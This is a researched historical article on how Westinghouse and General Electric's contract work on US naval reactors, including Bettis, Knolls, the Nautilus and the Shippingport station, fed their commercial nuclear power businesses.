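# How naval reactor work fed the commercial nuclear businesses of Westinghouse and General Electric

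## The government, the two companies and the first naval reactors

The US Navy's first nuclear reactors came out of laboratories that private companies ran for the government. Westinghouse ran the Bettis laboratory near Pittsburgh, and General Electric ran the Knolls laboratory near Schenectady, New York. Both companies made turbines, generators and other electrical equipment and had supplied the Navy for decades. From the mid-1950s they also sold reactors to electric utilities, and together they went on to supply most American nuclear power stations. The common account that these civilian reactors descend from submarine reactors fits Westinghouse much better than General Electric. The history is also relevant to current AI policy, since an AI company could likewise do contract work for a public project while selling products built on the same technology.

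### How a reactor makes steam

A nuclear power plant is a steam plant that gets its heat from splitting atoms. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, the nucleus can split, releasing heat and two or three more neutrons. Some of these neutrons split other nuclei, creating a chain reaction. The uranium sits in metal-clad fuel elements, which together form the core. Control rods of neutron-absorbing material slow the reaction as they slide into the core and stop it when they are fully in. A coolant flows past the fuel and carries off the heat, which is used to make steam. The steam turns a turbine, which drives a generator on land or a propeller shaft on a ship.

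Most reactors also need a moderator, a material that slows the neutrons, because slow neutrons split uranium 235 far more readily than fast ones. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water as both coolant and moderator.

In a pressurized-water reactor, the core sits inside a thick steel vessel, and high pressure keeps the water around it liquid. In a modern plant the pressure is about 155 times that of the atmosphere, and the water leaves the core at about 315°C. This radioactive water passes through tubes in a steam generator, boils a separate supply of water outside the tubes, and returns to the core. The two supplies never mix, so the turbine needs no radiation shield.

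A boiling-water reactor does not need a steam generator. It runs at about half the pressure of a pressurized-water reactor, the water boils in the core, and the steam usually goes straight to the turbine. This makes the plant simpler, but the steam in the turbine is slightly radioactive. General Electric later built its reactor business on this type. The Navy's designers had avoided it because engineers around 1950 expected bubbles in the core to make a reactor harder to control, according to *Nuclear Navy* (1974), a history by Hewlett and Duncan that the Atomic Energy Commission sponsored.

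Sodium-cooled reactors use molten metal instead of water. Sodium carries heat very well and stays liquid without high pressure, so the plant can run hotter and feed a more efficient turbine. It hardly slows neutrons, which suits it to a breeder, a reactor meant to produce more fuel than it consumes. The drawbacks are serious, especially in a submarine. Sodium is solid at room temperature, so heaters must keep the pipes warm whenever the reactor stops. It reacts violently with water, and in the steam generator only metal walls separate the two. Neutrons also turn some of the sodium into sodium-24, which emits strong gamma rays and has a half-life of about fifteen hours. A crew would have to wait many hours after shutdown before entering the reactor compartment to make repairs.

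### The government monopoly

President Truman signed the first Atomic Energy Act in August 1946. It created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that took over the Manhattan Project from the Army on 1 January 1947. The Act gave the Commission sole ownership of fissionable material and, with small research exceptions, of any plant able to produce it. That included power reactors, because some of the uranium in their fuel turns into plutonium. Manufacturers therefore could not sell reactors to utilities. A company that wanted experience with reactors had to get it as a contractor to the Commission.

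The Navy also had to go through the Commission. According to a history of the first nuclear submarine from the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association, the Commission was responsible for the core, the pressure vessel, the controls and the cooling circuit, up to the point where the coolant gives up its heat. The Navy could pay for the rest, which was the turbines, the hull and the work of fitting everything together.

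In August 1954, President Eisenhower signed a second Atomic Energy Act, which opened the reactor side of this monopoly to private companies. They could now build, own and operate reactors under a license from the Commission, and apply for access to much of the secret technical information. The Act also loosened the patent rules. The government still owned all fissionable material and leased it to license holders until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. When the 1954 Act created a market for reactors, Westinghouse had been designing a reactor at public expense for more than five years.

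### Laboratories under contract

Bettis and Knolls were contractor-operated laboratories, an arrangement the Commission inherited from the Manhattan Project. The government owns such a laboratory and pays its costs, while a private company employs the staff and manages the work.

The Bettis site was a former Pittsburgh airport of 160 acres with two hangars. Westinghouse bought the land on terms that let the government buy it later, and the government paid for the laboratories and shops. Under the full contract of July 1949, the Commission reimbursed the company's costs and added a fixed fee. Hewlett and Duncan put the estimated costs for the first full year at $2,431,430 and the fee at $121,570, or 5 percent. The rate fell to 4 percent on costs above $5 million and to 3 percent above $10 million. The fee stayed the same if actual costs differed from the estimate, so Westinghouse could not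 increase its fee by overspending.

This was a small return for a company that had to give up some of its best engineers, and managers elsewhere in Westinghouse objected that the company's profits came from conventional products. Gwilym Price, the company's president, overrode them. He feared that General Electric was already ahead, and he wanted Westinghouse to be able to enter a future civilian market for power reactors.

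Neither side could say in advance exactly what the work would be, so James Ramey, the Commission lawyer who drafted the Bettis contract, did not try to list every obligation. He had the parties promise to proceed "in a spirit of partnership and friendly cooperation". The government set the goals and specifications, and the company remained responsible for the technical work. The Navy's engineers in Washington could question, suggest and object, but they were not supposed to give the laboratory direct orders. Hewlett and Duncan concede that the line between suggestions and orders often blurred. Contractors came to treat every suggestion as an order, and the Navy's engineers sometimes rejected one solution after another until the laboratory offered the one they wanted.

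### Naval Reactors and its two laboratories

Those engineers in Washington worked for Captain Hyman Rickover, who had run the Navy's electrical equipment section during the Second World War. In 1946 the Navy sent him and four younger officers to the Manhattan Project site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn reactor technology. Engineers on loan from Westinghouse and General Electric were there for the same purpose.

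Rickover came to hold two posts, one in the Navy and one in the Commission. In August 1948 the Bureau of Ships, which designed the Navy's vessels and supervised their construction, set up a nuclear power branch under him. Early in 1949 the same group also became the naval reactors branch of the Commission's new division of reactor development. He could now draft a letter in which the Commission asked the Navy to do something, and then draft the Navy's consent, although getting both letters signed might still take weeks of persuasion. If one agency would not act, he could press it through the other. The joint office later took the name Naval Reactors. Rickover led it until he left the Navy in 1982, and the foreword to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990) calls his tenure unprecedented.

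Bettis had one mission from the start, the submarine reactor. In October 1948 Westinghouse created a separate atomic power division to work on nothing else, and on 10 December Westinghouse signed a preliminary contract with the Commission. The official history on the Naval Nuclear Laboratory's *Bettis Atomic Power Laboratory* page also dates the start of naval work at Bettis to 1948.

In 1946 General Electric agreed to run the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, and in return the government promised the company a nuclear laboratory, which became Knolls. The Naval Nuclear Laboratory's *Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory (KAPL)* page gives its original mission as support for Hanford, where chemists separated plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel. Hewlett and Duncan, however, take the words "atomic power" in the laboratory's name as a sign that the company mainly wanted a civilian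 power reactor. Both accounts can be right, since the Commission and General Electric wanted different things from the laboratory. In November 1949 the Commission ranked Hanford first among the company's assignments, followed by a civilian breeder reactor, the Navy's reactor and general research.

The Navy's project gained priority only in April 1950, after the Commission had shelved the breeder. Even then, about half the technical staff at Knolls stayed on Hanford work. The Commission needed General Electric to keep producing plutonium for weapons, which gave the company bargaining power that Westinghouse lacked.

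### From Argonne's design to the *Nautilus*

The type of reactor that Westinghouse became known for originated at Oak Ridge, where in 1946 the physicist Alvin Weinberg suggested a power reactor with pressurized water as both coolant and moderator. Late in 1947, a group at Oak Ridge under Harold Etherington, an engineer from the manufacturer Allis-Chalmers, began to study using such a reactor in ships. In 1948 the group moved to Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, where the Commission had decided to concentrate its reactor work.

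Argonne compared water, gas and sodium as coolants. The shield was the heaviest part of a naval plant and had to surround the reactor, so a small core saved a great deal of weight. A gas-cooled reactor would have been too bulky. A sodium-cooled one could be compact, but nearly every piece of equipment would have needed new development. A water-cooled reactor could also be compact, and according to the U.S. Naval Institute history, industry had decades of experience making most of the parts. Its steam would be cooler and its efficiency lower, but the Navy could accept that. Early in 1949 Rickover asked Argonne which type it would choose if it had to decide at once. Walter Zinn, the laboratory's director, replied in March that water was the most promising.

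Under the contract of December 1948, Argonne would supply the basic design and approve Westinghouse's drawings, while Westinghouse would do the detailed engineering, buy the materials and build the plant. Zinn had agreed that this division would cover only the first reactor, and that Westinghouse would handle later ones alone. By then Argonne had designed at least six operating reactors, while Westinghouse had built none. The partnership went badly at first. Zinn had other reactors to look after, and Bettis often lacked the data it needed from Argonne. By 1951 Rickover was moving the remaining engineering to Bettis as fast as he could.

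Bettis also took on the supply of zirconium, a metal that resists corrosion by hot water and absorbs few neutrons. The only American producer of the pure metal made about 86 pounds in 1948, at prices of $135 to $235 a pound. In July 1950 Rickover authorized Bettis to build a plant that could make 3,000 pounds a month, and the plant was running a little over twelve weeks later. Commercial light-water reactors still use zirconium alloys to clad their fuel.

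The first transfer of technology in this history went from public laboratories to a private company. Westinghouse took the concept and basic design from the government's scientists and learned to turn them into working equipment, which left it with a staff that had now done this once.

Westinghouse built the prototype, called Mark I, on the Commission's test site in the Idaho desert. It stood inside a section of submarine hull, with a tank of water around it to imitate the sea. Rickover's group had rejected a more spacious layout that would have made testing easier, because they wanted to find out whether everything would fit in a ship. The chain reaction started at the end of March 1953, and the plant first produced power on 31 May.

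Work on the ship's own reactor, Mark II, had begun in 1951, because waiting for results from Idaho would have meant a delay of about two years. The submarine *Nautilus* left its berth in Connecticut under nuclear power on 17 January 1955, after a national effort that cost about $200 million, according to the U.S. Naval Institute history. Bettis had grown from a handful of people to a few thousand and was already designing the reactor for the Shippingport power station. General Electric's sodium-cooled design went into the second nuclear submarine, the *Seawolf*.

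### Main events, 1946 to 1963

- **1946:** The first Atomic Energy Act establishes the government monopoly. General Electric takes over Hanford and starts the Knolls laboratory.
- **January 1947:** The Atomic Energy Commission takes control of the nuclear program from the Army.
- **December 1948:** Westinghouse signs its contract for a submarine reactor.
- **April 1950:** The Commission agrees to shift Knolls from the civilian breeder to a submarine reactor.
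- **May 1953:** Mark I produces power in Idaho.
- **August 1954:** The second Atomic Energy Act allows private companies to own reactors.
- **January 1955:** The *Nautilus* goes to sea.
- **December 1957:** The Shippingport power station starts up in Pennsylvania.
- **1960:** Two privately owned stations begin to supply electricity: Dresden in Illinois, with a General Electric boiling-water reactor, and Yankee in Massachusetts, with a Westinghouse pressurized-water reactor.
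- **December 1963:** A New Jersey utility announces that it will buy the Oyster Creek station from General Electric at a fixed price.

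## A cancelled carrier reactor becomes the Shippingport power station

Shippingport, the first full-scale nuclear power station in the United States, grew out of a reactor that Westinghouse was designing for an aircraft carrier. The Eisenhower administration cancelled the carrier reactor in April 1953. By July the Atomic Energy Commission had turned it into a civilian project under Rickover's group, with Westinghouse as the designer. Westinghouse began work on a large power reactor at public expense a year before the law let private companies own one.

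### The carrier reactor

In August 1950, soon after the Korean War began, the Navy's senior officer, Admiral Forrest Sherman, asked for a study of a nuclear-powered carrier. The idea moved slowly because the Commission needed its uranium for weapons, few other officers wanted the ship, and Sherman died in July 1951. In January 1952 Westinghouse delivered a study of six reactor designs and found five feasible for a carrier. Rickover's group picked ordinary water as the coolant and moderator, and the Commission assigned Rickover and Westinghouse to develop a prototype on land. Rickover expected the work to take four years and cost as much as $150 million.

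By then the prototype had acquired two more purposes. Electric power was short during the war and the weapons program wanted plutonium, so some officials hoped one reactor could supply both while testing a ship's engine. Rickover warned that these aims conflicted. A carrier reactor should run as long as possible without refueling, whereas plutonium for weapons has to leave the reactor early, because long exposure to neutrons makes it less useful in bombs. A power station does not need the rugged construction of a ship's plant. The Joint Chiefs of Staff combined the three purposes anyway. Hewlett and Duncan regard this as the fundamental error, because it left the project without a strong case on any single ground.

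The new administration was looking for savings. On 31 March 1953 Lewis Strauss, Eisenhower's adviser on atomic energy, told the National Security Council that ending the carrier reactor and the Air Force's nuclear aircraft would save more than $200 million a year. On 22 April the Council decided that national security did not require the carrier reactor. The official history traces the cancellation to the White House, though *Shippingport Atomic Power Station* (Davis, 2017) attributes it to the Navy. The Navy did little to prevent the cancellation. Some officers feared that talk of nuclear carriers would weaken support in Congress for the large conventional carriers they hoped to get each year.

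Gordon Dean, the Commission's chairman, objected at the April meeting that the decision would nearly end the government's work on civilian nuclear power, because the administration had also cancelled the Commission's only other power project, a sodium-cooled reactor. Eisenhower replied that he would consider a proposal to convert the carrier reactor to civilian use.

### Murray's rescue plan

After Strauss spoke in March, Thomas Murray, an engineer and one of the Commissioners, had already suggested to Dean that the Commission merge the carrier reactor with its civilian power work. Murray now led the drafting of the plan and presented it to Eisenhower on 4 May. On 30 April, Rickover had still been trying to save the naval version. On 6 May the National Security Council approved $7.9 million for research and development in the coming fiscal year, but no money for construction.

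The plan also needed support from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw the Commission. Its members had to decide whether the government should build a power reactor at all. Walker Cisler, president of the Detroit Edison Company, told them that a group of companies he led was ready to develop and build one. Murray answered that none of the 27 companies interested in atomic energy could develop a large power reactor at its own expense.

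At a hearing on 18 May, Democratic members led by Representative Chet Holifield warned that a few large companies might monopolize a new source of power, and they recommended a government project to prevent this. Their concern was part of a dispute over public and private ownership of electric power that went back at least to the founding of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer. The committee's Republican chairman, Sterling Cole, did not want to wait for private industry either, and he asked the House Appropriations Committee to add construction money.

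Holifield's remedy, government ownership, would keep the reactor out of private hands. But the engineers who learned to design it would work for Westinghouse, so the company could still gain an advantage from the experience.

### The dispute over who should build it

By the middle of May, Lawrence Hafstad, who directed the Commission's division of reactor development, had two plans to consider. Under Rickover's plan, Bettis would remove the shipboard features from the carrier design and continue the work. Westinghouse would design the reactor and a single utility would run the plant. Stuart McLain, the head of Hafstad's production reactor branch, wanted to spend a few months comparing reactor types first. Argonne was already spending almost $2 million a year on such studies under his guidance. McLain thought they might lead to a much larger reactor, and only a large reactor had any chance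 of making electricity at close to the cost of a conventional plant.

McLain also wanted the national laboratories and a range of companies to take part. He expected Rickover to concentrate the development at Bettis, as in the submarine project, which would leave other companies almost no chance to join the work.

Hafstad chose McLain's plan. He agreed that Rickover would produce a working reactor in the shortest time, but he expected Rickover to make as few changes as possible and to have no patience with ideas that needed years of testing. Duncan reports that people in the division also objected that pressurized water used too much uranium 235, which was scarce, and that building such a plant for international prestige might distort the development of the technology. Opponents also feared that once Rickover entered the civilian program, nobody could get him out.

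Murray and Rickover based their case on speed and the work Bettis had already done. Mark I, the submarine prototype, first produced power on 31 May, during the debate. Bettis had a trained staff, suppliers and a partly developed design, while McLain's plan began with a comparison on paper. Westinghouse Engineer, the company's technical magazine, later cited the advanced state of pressurized-water technology as an important reason for the choice. Murray also saw the plant as part of the Cold War. He argued that the United States depended on foreign uranium for its weapons and could keep those supplies only if it helped other countries develop nuclear power.

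### The votes of 16 June and 9 July

The Commissioners met without their staff on 16 June 1953, so no record of the discussion exists. They decided that the new reactor would follow the carrier design and that Rickover's group would be in charge, under Hafstad's general supervision. They also approved a directive from the group that specified slightly enriched uranium and pressurized ordinary water.

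This was guidance to the staff, not yet formal approval. On 1 July Strauss replaced Dean as chairman. Strauss was a retired admiral in the naval reserve and did not want to look like the Navy's agent. He and Henry Smyth, a physicist on the Commission, suspected that the specifications came straight from the ship. Rickover had to expand the paper and go through it with Smyth before both commissioners accepted that he had removed the naval features.

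The Commission took up the matter again on 9 July. Robert Peterson, the head of its industrial power branch, asked once more for a reactor large enough to have a chance of being economical. Rickover replied that industry could not yet make a pressure vessel for a reactor that large. A courier then brought in a letter from Cole, who wrote that Congress would probably provide $7 million to start construction, but that his committee was concerned about "too heavy emphasis on the Navy aspects". He asked to see the Commission's plan of organization before it took effect.

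Strauss thought it wise to wait. Murray suspected that the power industry had prompted the letter to take the project away from Rickover, and he told his colleagues that the real question was whether the Commission or the Joint Committee ran the atomic energy program. The Commission then reaffirmed its June decision. This account leans toward Murray's side because Hewlett and Duncan drew on his diary and on a recollection by his assistant James Dunford, who had come from Rickover's staff and later returned to it.

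The opposition continued into August. Members of the General Advisory Committee, the Commission's outside advisers, complained that nobody had consulted them. Hafstad brought in scientists from the national laboratories, who implied in their talks that the decision was a mistake. They did not want to spend nearly all the money for power reactors on a design that offered no impressive advance. On 20 August the Secretary of the Navy, Robert Anderson, told Strauss that the Navy wanted no part of a project without a military use, and he offered to move Rickover to another post if his presence caused difficulties. Murray persuaded the Commission to decline the offer, and by the end of the month its decision was secure.

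A year later the administration revived the prototype for a nuclear carrier. Bettis was then developing both a ship reactor and a civilian reactor, and in September 1954 it reorganized its staff around four projects, three of them naval.

### The contracts with Westinghouse and Duquesne Light

Westinghouse got the reactor work without having to bid for it. On 9 October 1953 it signed a supplement to its existing contract with the Commission, agreeing to design, make, assemble and test the reactor and the equipment that carried heat from it. The estimated cost for fiscal year 1954 was $19.5 million, about eight times the estimate for the first full year of work at Bettis. The Joint Committee mildly criticized the choice of Westinghouse. Hewlett and Duncan attribute this criticism to companies that had hoped to take part.

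The Commission did hold a competition for the utility that would build the rest of the station and operate it. Murray announced the project to utility executives in Chicago on 22 October, but only two proposals had arrived by the end of November. A formal invitation brought the total to nine by February 1954. The best came from the Duquesne Light Company, which supplied Pittsburgh with electricity. It offered:

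- a site that it owned at Shippingport, on the Ohio River 25 miles northwest of the city
- a turbine and generator plant, built at its own expense
- operation and maintenance of the whole station
- $5 million toward developing and building the reactor, which the Commission would own
- payment for the reactor's steam equivalent to 8 mills per kilowatt-hour, a mill being a tenth of a cent.

The Commission's staff estimated that Duquesne would contribute more than $30 million over a five-year contract, compared with $24 million for the next best offer. The government could also cancel at any time without a termination charge. Duquesne offered a generous price for the steam, about twice the local price of electricity, even though it still had to run the steam through its own turbine. According to Time's *Atomic Energy*, coal plants in the Ohio Valley sold electricity for about 4 mills per kilowatt-hour,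 and the national average was 7 to 8.

Philip Fleger, Duquesne's chairman, had several reasons for the proposal. Murray's speech had persuaded him that nuclear power mattered to national security, and he feared the government would develop it alone if industry did not offer good terms. The proposal also limited what his fairly small company could lose. He was betting that the Commission would cover the extra cost of nuclear power after the first contract, and he thought the publicity would justify the investment in any case. Duquesne and the Commission signed their contract on 3 November 1954.

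Westinghouse was pleased with the result, since Duquesne was one of its oldest customers and the site was close to Bettis. Westinghouse built the main coolant pumps itself. Combustion Engineering made the pressure vessel, and Foster Wheeler and Babcock & Wilcox made the steam generators.

### From a ship's plant to a power station

The Commission wanted a net output of 60 megawatts of electricity, a first core that would last for 3,000 hours at full power, quick refueling and simple controls. Water would cool the reactor at 2,000 pounds per square inch, about 136 times atmospheric pressure. It would enter the core at 264°C, leave at 281°C and make steam at 600 pounds per square inch. Hotter water would have made the plant more efficient, but keeping it liquid would have required higher pressure and therefore more expensive equipment. A little over a quarter of the reactor's 225 megawatts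 of heat became electricity for Duquesne's customers.

Many of the main parts, including the canned motor pumps, were enlarged versions of equipment from Mark I. In an ordinary pump, the motor sits outside the liquid and drives the pump through a shaft. Some liquid always leaks past the shaft seal, which was unacceptable for water that might be radioactive. In a canned pump, the shaft and the motor's rotor run in the water inside a sealed casing, so there is no shaft seal to leak. Shippingport had four cooling circuits, each with its own pump and steam generator. Bettis used two kinds of steam generator to gain experience with both.

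Scaling up was difficult. The pressure vessel was about 33 feet high and weighed 264 tons, and Duncan describes it as the largest that industry could make at the time, which supports what Rickover told the Commission in July 1953. The fuel also limited output in 1953, and overcoming that limit took years of further development. The second core, which went into service in the same station in 1965, produced more than twice the power of the first, according to the Naval Reactors Historical Association's *Shippingport*.

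Shippingport's reactor, like those in the submarines, also tended to hold its power level on its own. When the water entering the core became cooler, it grew denser and slowed neutrons better, so the reactor produced more heat. Warmer water had the opposite effect. The operators therefore needed to move the control rods only for large changes in output.

Other features were new to Rickover's group. A station on land could use heavy, bulky concrete for its shielding, and it had to work with the kind of turbine and generator that utilities normally bought. It would also stand near a large population. Bettis put the reactor and its cooling circuits inside a series of connected airtight steel vessels, most of them underground, with a concrete wall around them. If a pipe burst, these vessels would hold the radioactive steam. They backed up the metal cladding on the fuel and the sealed cooling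 system, which were also barriers.

Rickover's staff set out general rules before Bettis settled the details, and nobody could change a rule without Rickover's approval. One rule required the reactor to shut down even with a control rod stuck in its highest position. Another required the plant to be able to remove, without outside power, the heat that fuel keeps producing after shutdown. On 4 November 1957 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told Strauss in a letter, *Pressurized Water Reactor* (1957), that it found the safeguards and operating procedures adequate.

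### The seed-and-blanket core

Submarine reactors used highly enriched uranium, in which most of the atoms are uranium 235. This kept the core small, but the fuel was costly and the weapons program needed it. For the carrier, Bettis had studied slightly enriched uranium, whose uranium 235 content is closer to the 0.7 percent found in natural uranium. Nobody had yet built a reactor of that type.

In September 1953 Alvin Radkowsky, the chief physicist in Rickover's group, proposed using two kinds of fuel in one core. A "seed" of highly enriched uranium would drive the reaction, and a much larger "blanket" of natural uranium would surround it. Physicists at Bettis changed the seed from a central cylinder into a ring, with blanket fuel inside and outside it, to spread the power more evenly.

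The first core had 32 seed assemblies that held about 75 kilograms of uranium 235 in metal plates. Its 113 blanket assemblies held about 14 tons of natural uranium. On these figures, uranium 235 made up roughly 1.3 percent of all the uranium in the core. The core was therefore slightly enriched on average, although it contained only highly enriched and natural uranium.

Neither the seed nor the blanket could sustain a chain reaction alone. Neutrons escaped from the seed into the blanket and split some of the uranium-235 there. Uranium-238 atoms in the blanket captured other neutrons and, after two radioactive decays, became plutonium-239, which can also split and release energy. The blanket supplied more than half of the station's power.

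The arrangement also let operators replace the seed when it ran down and leave the blanket in the reactor. Bettis could begin designing the blanket before determining how much enriched uranium the seed would need, which helped with a tight schedule.

### The choice of uranium dioxide

The blanket fuel was harder to develop than the seed fuel, which could draw on Bettis's work for the *Nautilus*. Blanket fuel had to last through at least two seeds in hot water and intense radiation without swelling or corroding. Pure uranium metal could not do this. If the cladding failed and water corroded the fuel, radioactive material would spread through the cooling system and might force the plant to shut down.

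From 1953 Bettis tested alloys of uranium with molybdenum, niobium and silicon. Uranium-molybdenum looked best until the summer of 1954, when samples from a test reactor showed that corrosion was likely to be severe. Molybdenum also absorbed too many neutrons. The alternative was uranium dioxide, a ceramic that Bettis had studied much less. Rickover at first preferred the alloys because he expected the oxide to reveal just as many problems if Bettis studied it as much.

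Rickover had to choose a fuel before July 1955, when production would have to start if he chose alloy. Oxide production could wait until the end of the year. On 26 April 1955 he went to Bettis and heard the arguments for both fuels. He also telephoned a metallurgist in Britain, and according to Duncan the call, if anything, strengthened the case for alloys. Rickover chose the oxide anyway. Corrosion is a form of oxidation, and uranium dioxide is already oxidized, so it should keep its shape in contact with hot water. Bettis would press the oxide into pellets and seal them in tubes of zirconium alloy.

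He made this choice on incomplete evidence, but the fuel lasted longer than planned. Bettis had designed the blanket to last 8,000 hours at full power. By August 1961 it had run for about 13,700 hours with two seeds, and inspectors found it in excellent condition.

### Construction and the 1957 review

Eisenhower started the groundbreaking by remote control from Denver on 6 September 1954. The schedule that Rickover approved in March 1955 allowed 24 months to install everything, although the design was only 15 percent complete. Strauss wanted the United States to have the world's first full-scale nuclear power station, but Britain's Calder Hall, which also made plutonium for weapons, began supplying the public in October 1956.

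Steel shortages, strikes and late deliveries soon put Shippingport behind schedule. The Dravo Corporation, which was to install the piping and equipment around the reactor, could not start on time and then had too few experienced supervisors and welders. Rickover was used to contractors who depended on Navy work, and he had much less influence over construction foremen and labor unions. His own project managers tried to keep him away from the site because they feared a sharp remark from him would cause a walkout.

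In July 1953 Rickover estimated that the entire station, including the site, the generating equipment and the first load of fuel, would cost $55 million to build. Estimates for just the nuclear part later rose from $37.7 million to $45 million in the summer of 1956 and to $55 million in January 1957. Most of the later increase came from construction and services. Installation alone rose from $3.2 million in the 1954 estimate to $12.8 million, while the estimates for the core and other parts did not rise unusually fast.

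In February 1957, a review committee appointed by the Commission's director of reactor development reported that Westinghouse had not taken full responsibility for financial control. Bettis and Rickover's group had watched the technical work closely but had given too little attention to subcontractors' spending. The committee recommended that the Commission give future large construction projects to one main contractor instead of running them through a research and development organization, and Rickover agreed. Hewlett and Duncan defend the project, arguing that its overruns were not far above what could be expected for a first plant on such a schedule. The review still qualifies the reputation of Rickover's methods. Bettis was very good at designing reactors but had no special skill in managing a building site, and the Commission paid the extra costs.

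Workers lowered the 58-ton core into the vessel on 6 October 1957, and the chain reaction started on 2 December. Duquesne first fed power into its network on 18 December, after a final dispute over a government representative in the control room. The station reached its full output of 60 megawatts on 23 December. *Time* put the spending by the government and Duquesne at $110 million over three years.

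### What the electricity cost

The first seed lasted until 7 October 1959. By then it had run for the equivalent of 5,806 hours at full power, almost twice its design life, and the station had generated 388 million kilowatt-hours. Shippingport could start up, shut down and follow changes in demand faster than Duquesne's conventional plants. Its main problems were in the steam system, and three coolant pumps failed in the first four years.

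The electricity was very expensive. Hewlett and Duncan give Rickover's estimate of operating costs as about 64 mills "per kilowatt of generating capacity", compared with about 6 mills for an average steam plant. The unit must be a mistake, because at that rate a 60-megawatt station would have cost less than $4,000 to operate. The figure makes sense per kilowatt-hour, the unit in which *Time* gave almost the same number, up to 65 mills.

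The station produced 388 million kilowatt-hours in less than two years. At 64 mills per kilowatt-hour, compared with 6 mills for conventional power, this electricity cost roughly $22.5 million more than conventional power would have. The true excess may be slightly lower, at about $20 million, because the official total probably includes electricity that the station used itself. Running for 5,806 hours at 60 megawatts would produce only about 348 million kilowatt-hours. At 8 mills per kilowatt-hour, Duquesne would have paid only about $3 million for the steam, so the government bore most of the excess.

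These figures are a poor guide to what later reactors would cost. Shippingport was the first of its kind and too small to benefit from economies of scale. It was also a test facility, with more instruments and duplicate equipment than an ordinary station needed. Up to October 1959 it had generated only about 37 percent of what it could have produced by running constantly at full power. Rickover also thought false optimism more dangerous than an exaggerated estimate.

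McLain and Peterson were right that a plant of this size could not compete with coal, and Westinghouse had never expected it to. But their plan would not necessarily have produced a better reactor, since a larger plant would have started later and needed a pressure vessel that no company had yet made. For its money, the government got an early demonstration that a pressurized-water reactor could run reliably on a utility's network.

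John McCone, who succeeded Strauss as the Commission's chairman, visited Shippingport and Rickover's laboratories in September 1958. He admired the work but thought the methods so elaborate and expensive that a civilian industry was unlikely to adopt them. Rickover's engineers told him that industry would have to meet the same standards.

### What industry copied and what it dropped

Reactor manufacturers adopted the blanket fuel, uranium dioxide in zirconium-alloy tubes, and it became the usual fuel for light-water reactors. Instead of the seed-and-blanket core, they used slightly enriched uranium throughout, an arrangement Bettis had first considered for the carrier.

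Duncan explains the choice mainly by cost. A seed-and-blanket core needed two expensive kinds of fuel element, while a slightly enriched core needed only one and produced its power more evenly. Radkowsky's design also saved scarce uranium and ran a long time between refuelings. Both qualities mattered to the Navy, which wanted cores that would last as long as the ship. By the 1960s, uranium was plentiful for utilities, and they could accept more frequent refueling.

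Rickover kept promoting the design and in 1962 obtained money to study a much larger version. In 1963 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, asked its members whether such research was worthwhile; 39 said yes, many with reservations, and 30 said no. One member said that almost any pressurized-water reactor could use the core if there were ever a reason to.

The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International calls Rickover "the father of the civilian nuclear power industry". The history of the fuel supports part of that claim, although commercial fuel did not come directly from the submarine. Industry dropped the seed, the part of the core closest to submarine fuel. The oxide fuel it kept came from the same naval laboratory, but Bettis developed it for a civilian power station. Westinghouse's engineers had done much of that work, and the company was already trying to sell its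 own reactors before Shippingport started up.

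## How Westinghouse turned naval experience into a reactor business

In 1952 Westinghouse set up a group to sell civilian reactors, a year before the Commission approved Shippingport and two years before private companies could own a reactor. The group worked apart from Bettis, and few of its first staff came from there. Even so, its first large plant, at Rowe in Massachusetts, used the type of reactor that Bettis had developed for submarines. By 1964 two of the men who had managed Shippingport for Westinghouse had also run the commercial business.

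### The commercial organization

Westinghouse named the group the Commercial Atomic Power Activity and housed it in Pittsburgh. Arnold writes in *John Wistar Simpson*, a memorial tribute to the Bettis director who later led the group, that Rickover worked hard to keep his technical staff at Bettis. Westinghouse began with just a few people from the laboratory and hired outsiders where it could. Arnold became an engineering manager in the company's reactor business, so he knew the organization well but was hardly neutral about it.

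The names are easy to confuse because Westinghouse's "atomic power division" was Bettis in 1948, but by 1965 the Atomic Power Division was its commercial organization. That organization was already publishing reports by 1960, as the Atomic Power Department.

In September 1953 Westinghouse also created an atomic equipment department, again independent of Bettis, to make the nonnuclear parts of reactor plants commercially. Hewlett and Duncan report that it started in temporary quarters at McKeesport, near Bettis, and moved late in 1954 to a new plant at Cheswick, Pennsylvania. An atomic fuel department followed, with plants at Cheswick and Blairsville.

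The company took a larger risk with a materials-testing reactor at Waltz Mill, Pennsylvania. John Simpson described it in his memoir, *Nuclear Power from Underseas to Outer Space* (1994), which the blog post *Notes from Simpson and Levy (each wrote a book)* (2008) excerpts. The new industry lacked some of the tools it needed, and the Commission urged companies to build such a reactor. Westinghouse received its construction permit on 3 July 1957 and began operating the reactor two years later. Customers paid to have samples placed in the core, usually for 21 days, to find out how radiation affected the samples.

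This private reactor depended on government fuel. A staff paper for the Atomic Energy Commission recommended allocating it 76 kilograms of uranium 235, about as much as the seed of Shippingport's first core contained. On 3 April 1960 some of the fuel partly melted, releasing radioactive krypton and xenon, and Westinghouse evacuated the site. The company restarted the reactor in October but retired it in March 1962. Simpson links the closure to testing reactors that the government had built in the meantime. Decades later the site still needed an expensive cleanup.

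### Managers who moved from Bettis

Charles Weaver, the first head of Bettis, became Westinghouse's vice president for atomic power development in 1955. Simpson succeeded him at the laboratory.

Simpson had worked for Westinghouse since 1937, when he graduated from the Naval Academy but could not get a commission because of poor eyesight. He designed switchboards for Navy ships and began working with Rickover in 1939. After studying reactors at Oak Ridge, he rose through the engineering staff at Bettis and managed the Shippingport project. According to Shirk (2011), he was elected a company vice president in 1958.

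In 1959 Simpson left Bettis, against Rickover's wishes, to work on nuclear rockets. Westinghouse put him in charge of both its new Astronuclear Laboratory and its commercial power group. Sidney Krasik, who had led the physics work on Shippingport's core, and several others from Bettis also moved to the rocket laboratory. Arnold writes that Bettis transferred some of its operations to General Electric's Knolls laboratory as a result of Simpson's departure, which would mean that Westinghouse lost some of its naval work.

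Joseph Rengel made the same move that year. He had also joined Westinghouse from the Naval Academy in 1937, and worked in its marine, transportation and defense businesses before coming to Bettis in 1954. According to his biography in Westinghouse Engineer (1965), he managed the large ship reactor and then, from August 1955, the Shippingport reactor. He moved to the commercial division in 1959 to manage the development of a large power plant, and became the division's general manager in 1964.

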